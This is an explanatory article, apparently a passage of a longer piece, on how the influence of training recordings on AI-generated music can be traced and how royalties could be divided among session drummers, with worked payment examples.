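A Munich court went further on 31 July 2026, according to the law firm CMS. It ruled largely for GEMA, the German collecting society for songwriters and publishers, and held that storing protected songs in Suno's model infringes the right of reproduction. If higher courts agree, the model would resemble a sampler with the records already loaded, and Suno would need a licence in Germany whatever its users generated. The ruling isn't final, and it doesn't settle how to divide the licence money.

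### Leaving one recording out

Mannis-Gardner's question about "Paper Planes" is close to how researchers define influence. They ask how likely a model would have been to produce a given song if one recording had been missing from its training. Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Computational Copyright*, a working paper they have since revised, write this as a subtraction:

**influence of a recording = score of the song with all recordings − score of the song without that recording**

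The score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the model would produce the song. Suppose a model generates a fill of three drum hits with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5. The probability of the whole fill is their product, 0.1. Retraining the model without one funk record lowers the probability of the second hit to 0.2, and that of the fill to 0.05. The funk record's influence is ln 0.1 − ln 0.05, or about 0.69. A negative result would mean that the record had made the fill less likely.

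Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the influence on a whole song is the sum of the influences on its notes. If a film used only eight bars of an AI-generated song, an administrator could in principle trace the influences on just those bars.

The definition works badly for famous drum breaks. If someone removed "Funky Drummer" from the training set, the model could still learn the break from the many records that sample it. The original and each record that samples it might therefore score close to zero, even though removing all of them would change the output a great deal.

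This method is also impractical to apply directly, because a company with a million recordings would have to retrain its model a million times. Training makes small adjustments to a model's internal settings so that each recording becomes more probable. As a shortcut, researchers calculate the adjustment that would make a particular training recording more probable, and the one that would do the same for the generated song. If both adjustments push the settings in the same direction, the recording probably helped to produce the song. The calculation requires access to the model itself, which outsiders normally don't have.

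### How accurate the estimates are

Deng and colleagues tested the shortcut on two models, one trained on 5,000 passages of mostly classical piano music and the other on 28,000 pop melodies with their harmonies. They then retrained each model with different random groups of pieces left out, and checked whether removing the groups with the highest estimated influence made the most difference. A perfectly matched ranking would score 1, and guessing would score about 0. The better of two methods scored 0.35 on the piano music and 0.41 on the pop songs.

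The researchers consider a rank correlation of 0.41 reasonably high. It is clearly better than guessing, but it accounts for only about 17% of the variation in the rankings, which is not much to base someone's income on. The models also worked with written notes rather than audio, and the pop data had no drum parts, so the test can't show whether the method would recognise a drummer's contribution.

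In *Functional Dependency beyond Similarity*, Han, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained four existing music models further on 30,000 ten-second audio clips, generated 480 pieces from text prompts, and estimated every clip's influence on every piece with six methods and three variants. Earlier researchers had noticed that a few training items rank among the most influential for almost any output. Han and colleagues measured this effect by splitting each influence score into three parts: the clip's average influence on all the pieces, its extra influence on a group of related pieces, and the remainder specific to one piece.

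The general part accounted for 1.4% to 65.1% of the variation in scores, depending on the method and the model, compared with 0.2% expected by chance. Two services using different tracing methods on the same model could therefore pay very different people.

Han and colleagues also found that general influence is real. When they retrained the models without the 3,000 clips that had the most general influence, the generated pieces became less probable than when they removed 3,000 random clips. A recording that improves everything a model produces has arguably earned a little from every song, but a user who asks for a bossa nova might not expect part of the payment to go to the same few recordings that are paid for every other song. Han and colleagues want payment systems to separate general influence from the rest, so that people can see what they are paying for.

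The group part mostly doesn't correspond to genre, so a service couldn't easily use it to set aside a share for jazz or reggaeton. Two pieces in the same group had the same genre at most 20% of the time, compared with 8% by chance.

### Looking for recordings that sound alike

Another approach is to compare the generated song with the training recordings and treat the closest ones as its sources. This is easier because it needs only the audio. Software converts each recording into a list of numbers describing its sound, then looks for the lists nearest to the generated song's.

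Resemblance was a poor guide to influence when Deng and colleagues put three similarity measures through the same retraining test on the pop songs. The measures scored between 0.01 and 0.07. They did agree with the influence estimates about the few most influential pieces, so they might catch the cases that look most like sampling. But some pieces that closely resembled an output had made it less likely, and others that sounded quite different had influenced it strongly. The researchers call the second group "hidden influencers", and a scheme based on similarity would pay nothing for their use.

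Yu and Liu (2026), in *TrueMuse*, tested similarity methods on what should have been an easier task. They trained three existing music generators a little further, each time on a single melody or on three or six clips of one instrument, musician or genre, and ended up with 648 models and 95,456 generated samples. Because they knew which clips they had added, they could check whether a similarity search found them among 228,000 unrelated ones.

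With three clips (one for melodies), the search put this share of the source clips among its ten closest matches:

| What the added clips had in common | Source clips found |
|---|---|
| Instrument | 46.5% |
| Musician | 30.5% |
| Melody | 23.9% |
| Genre | 10.1% |

Drums were among the 25 instruments, so a record with a prominent drum part may be easier to trace than most. But the results got worse with more sources, and a commercial model may have learned from millions of recordings. When Yu and Liu used six clips instead of three, the average fell from 30.9% to 21.0%, even with software they had trained specially for the search.

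The test is slightly harsh because it counts only the added clips as sources, when the music the generators had already learned from must also have influenced what they produced. Yu and Liu couldn't compare similarity with the model-based methods because the researchers who developed those methods for music had not released their code.

Similarity may be more useful for credit than for payment. In *AI-tribution*, Barnett, Pruyne and colleagues (2026) built a tool that shows people which training songs most resemble the one they have just generated. Twenty-six musicians, media makers and ordinary listeners each tried it for half an hour and mostly liked it. A list of similar songs can interest people even if it isn't a complete account of the sources. Music generators produce near-copies too rarely for every participant to have seen one, so the researchers had to stage parts of the study.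 The rarity of near-copies is further evidence that sampling is a poor description of the typical output.

### Recording what the user chose

In *Attribution-by-Design*, a proposal from Sony AI, Morreale, Hutiri and colleagues (2025) argue that resemblance doesn't establish cause, and that people may never be able to interpret what happens inside a model well enough to trace influence. They would avoid this problem by recording the sources as the software makes the song.

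Under their plan, a user picks one or more reference songs from a licensed catalogue. The service checks that the artists' conditions allow the use, generates a song based on the references, and pays the people behind them. The user could ask for the guitar from one record and the voice from another, or give the references different weights. A user who can't name a suitable song could type a description, and the software would pick references from the catalogue.

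This would bring AI generation much closer to sampling, because the source would be known and permission given in advance. It could also suit drummers, because the service would have a record if a user picked "Funky Drummer" for its drums. Clyde Stubblefield got no such record from most of the producers who sampled him.

The log would show exactly which reference the user chose, but not how much the model used it. The model might follow the reference closely, or produce something it could have made without it. The plan also does little for recordings from which the model learned how drums sound but which nobody picks as a reference. Morreale and colleagues expect companies to license training music by contract, and they try to reduce its role in the output, but they don't offer a way to divide the money paid for training.

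### Schemes in use

Water & Music's *How music AI attribution actually works* divides music AI companies into two groups. Musical AI, Sureel and Soundverse say they can track influence inside a model. LANDR, SourceAudio and Lemonaide split the money according to how much of the training data each rights holder supplied, which needs no tracing.

Sureel has the most prominent partners. In September 2025 it became one of the first two start-ups to work with the Swedish collecting society STIM on a pilot licence for AI music, according to Interspace Music's *Warner Music Group Acquires AI Technology Firm Sureel AI*. Because the licence is collective, an AI company can deal with STIM instead of each of its members. STIM represents songwriters and publishers, so a session drummer would have no claim to money from the licence unless she had also co-written the song.

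In July 2026 Sureel AI and Symphonic Distribution announced an opt-in scheme for independent artists, labels and managers. It uses Sureel's technology to track the use of compositions, lyrics and recordings in AI-generated music. This scheme is also designed for rights owners, so a hired player would depend on the owner to pass on a share of any payment.

Interspace Music also reports that Warner has finalised its purchase of Sureel. Warner Music Group's announcement of 10 June 2026 uses "acquires" in its headline, but its text refers only to "an agreement to acquire Sureel AI". According to the announcement, Sureel's technology breaks each work into component parts to create its "AI DNA", then traces how AI models use them. The announcement gives no accuracy figures.

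Warner says Sureel will keep operating as a standalone platform for the whole industry. *華納音樂買下Sureel，強化AI時代音樂版權追蹤* (陳, 2026), a report on the Taiwanese technology site iThome, notes that Sureel had long called for independent third-party attribution. Sureel's own independence will be harder to promise once a major label owns it. If an AI company used Sureel's scores to divide money between Warner and Universal, Universal would have good reason to ask for an outside audit. The same report cites Billboard on researchers who doubt that anyone can measure one work's contribution to a model trained on tens of millions of works.

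In *Licensing AI music*, Berger argues that the industry should stop trying to trace AI outputs to particular recordings. She thinks every output reflects the whole training set, so AI companies should pay for all the music they train on, whether or not an output resembles it. She cites as a precedent the levy on blank media and recorders, which pays for home copying that nobody can track. Her plan would measure how much music a company used, so a ten-minute recording would presumably earn more than a three-minute one. The American levy, however, brought session players very little money.

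### Dividing $1,000 among four drummers

Suppose an AI music service sets aside $1,000 for hired players, and its model was trained on four recordings, each with one hired drummer. The service could divide the money by any of three rules. The first pays according to each recording's traced influence, and the second pays the same amount for each recording. The third uses the Special Payments Fund's formula, which is based on recent union wages.

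| Recording | Influence score | Drummer's weighted wages | By influence | Equal | Pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funk single, 1972 | 60 | $0 | $600 | $250 | $0 |
| Pop hit, 1988 | 20 | $2,000 | $200 | $250 | $200 |
| Soul ballad, 2021 | 12 | $5,000 | $120 | $250 | $500 |
| Dance record, 2023 | 8 | $3,000 | $80 | $250 | $300 |

The funk drummer, who has retired, does best under tracing and gets nothing from the pool. The ballad drummer gains most from the pool because she works the most, although her record contributed little to the generated song. Her $500 is easier to defend as compensation for sessions she may lose to the software than as payment for what the software learned from her.

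Equal payment gives the drummer on the pop hit the most money, but only $50 more than the next-best rule. In practice, it would mainly benefit the owners of large catalogues, including catalogues of stock music that few people play. It would also tempt owners to supply ten short tracks instead of one long one, which is a reason to pay by the minute instead of by the recording, as Berger's plan might.

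Someone still has to decide how to turn tracing scores into money. Deng and colleagues compared several ways of doing so in a simulation with 500 generated pieces. The top 1% of training pieces collected 59.6% of the royalties when the money from each generated piece went only to its most influential source, and 2.6% when it was split equally among its 500 most influential sources. In the example, the first method would give the funk drummer the whole $1,000. Another of their methods pays by rank, so the second recording gets half as much as the first and the third gets a third as much. The four drummers would then receive $480, $240, $160 and $120.

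### When the tracing is wrong

Because the total is fixed, any money one drummer loses to a tracing error goes to the others. If the service used a similarity search that missed the funk single because the generated song sounds nothing like it, the other three drummers would receive $500, $300 and $200. They would have no reason to complain, and the funk drummer would probably never find out.

General influence can change the shares just as much. Suppose that 50 of the funk single's 60 points are influence it has on every song the model makes. If the service decided to pay only for what was particular to this song, the scores would be 10, 20, 12 and 8:

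| Recording | All influence | Only influence particular to this song | Funk single missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funk single, 1972 | $600 | $200 | $0 |
| Pop hit, 1988 | $200 | $400 | $500 |
| Soul ballad, 2021 | $120 | $240 | $300 |
| Dance record, 2023 | $80 | $160 | $200 |

The first two columns differ because of policy, not a mistake, and the difference costs the funk drummer $400. He would have little chance of challenging it unless the service published its method.

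Venable's *Attribution, Compensation, and Economics* (2026) argues that attribution doesn't have to be certain, only "fit-for-purpose". Royalty systems already rely on samples and approximations.

This is a reasonable standard for random errors, which tend to cancel out. If the tracing were typically wrong by $300 in either direction on the funk drummer's $600, his average error over 10,000 similar songs would be only about $3 a song. But averaging doesn't help if the method misses his contribution every time. A label with a million recordings can expect to be overpaid for some and underpaid for others, while a drummer who played on one influential record has nothing to offset a mistake. A system could therefore be accurate enough for Warner and still be unfair to him.

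### Players whose names are missing

Even perfect tracing would identify only a recording. Someone would still have to find out who played on it, and the royalty data is often unreliable. Hypebot's *Even the Biggest Songs in History Have Metadata Problems* (2026) describes research that found questionable links in the data for some of the most famous songs ever released. Those links concern songwriters, whose credits the industry generally documents more carefully than drummers'.

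Suppose the service's data doesn't name the drummer on the dance record. Tracing sets aside $80 for the record and equal payment sets aside $250, but she can't receive either sum until someone finds the session report. The pool pays her $300 straight away, because it needs only her wage records. It can't do the same for the funk drummer, who has no recent wages, or for a programmer who has always worked outside the union.

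Abramson's 1999 plan for sampling suggests a compromise. The service could pay the drummers it can name according to their influence and put the rest of the money into the pool. The unnamed drummer's $80 would then be split among the three drummers who still work. Her share would be $24, less than she would have earned if her name were in the data. The funk drummer would keep his $600.

If the pop hit had used a LinnDrum instead of a live drummer, good session data might list the programmer. Tracing and equal payment could then get money to the programmer, but the data would be very unlikely to list Art Wood, whose drum strokes the model would have learned from.
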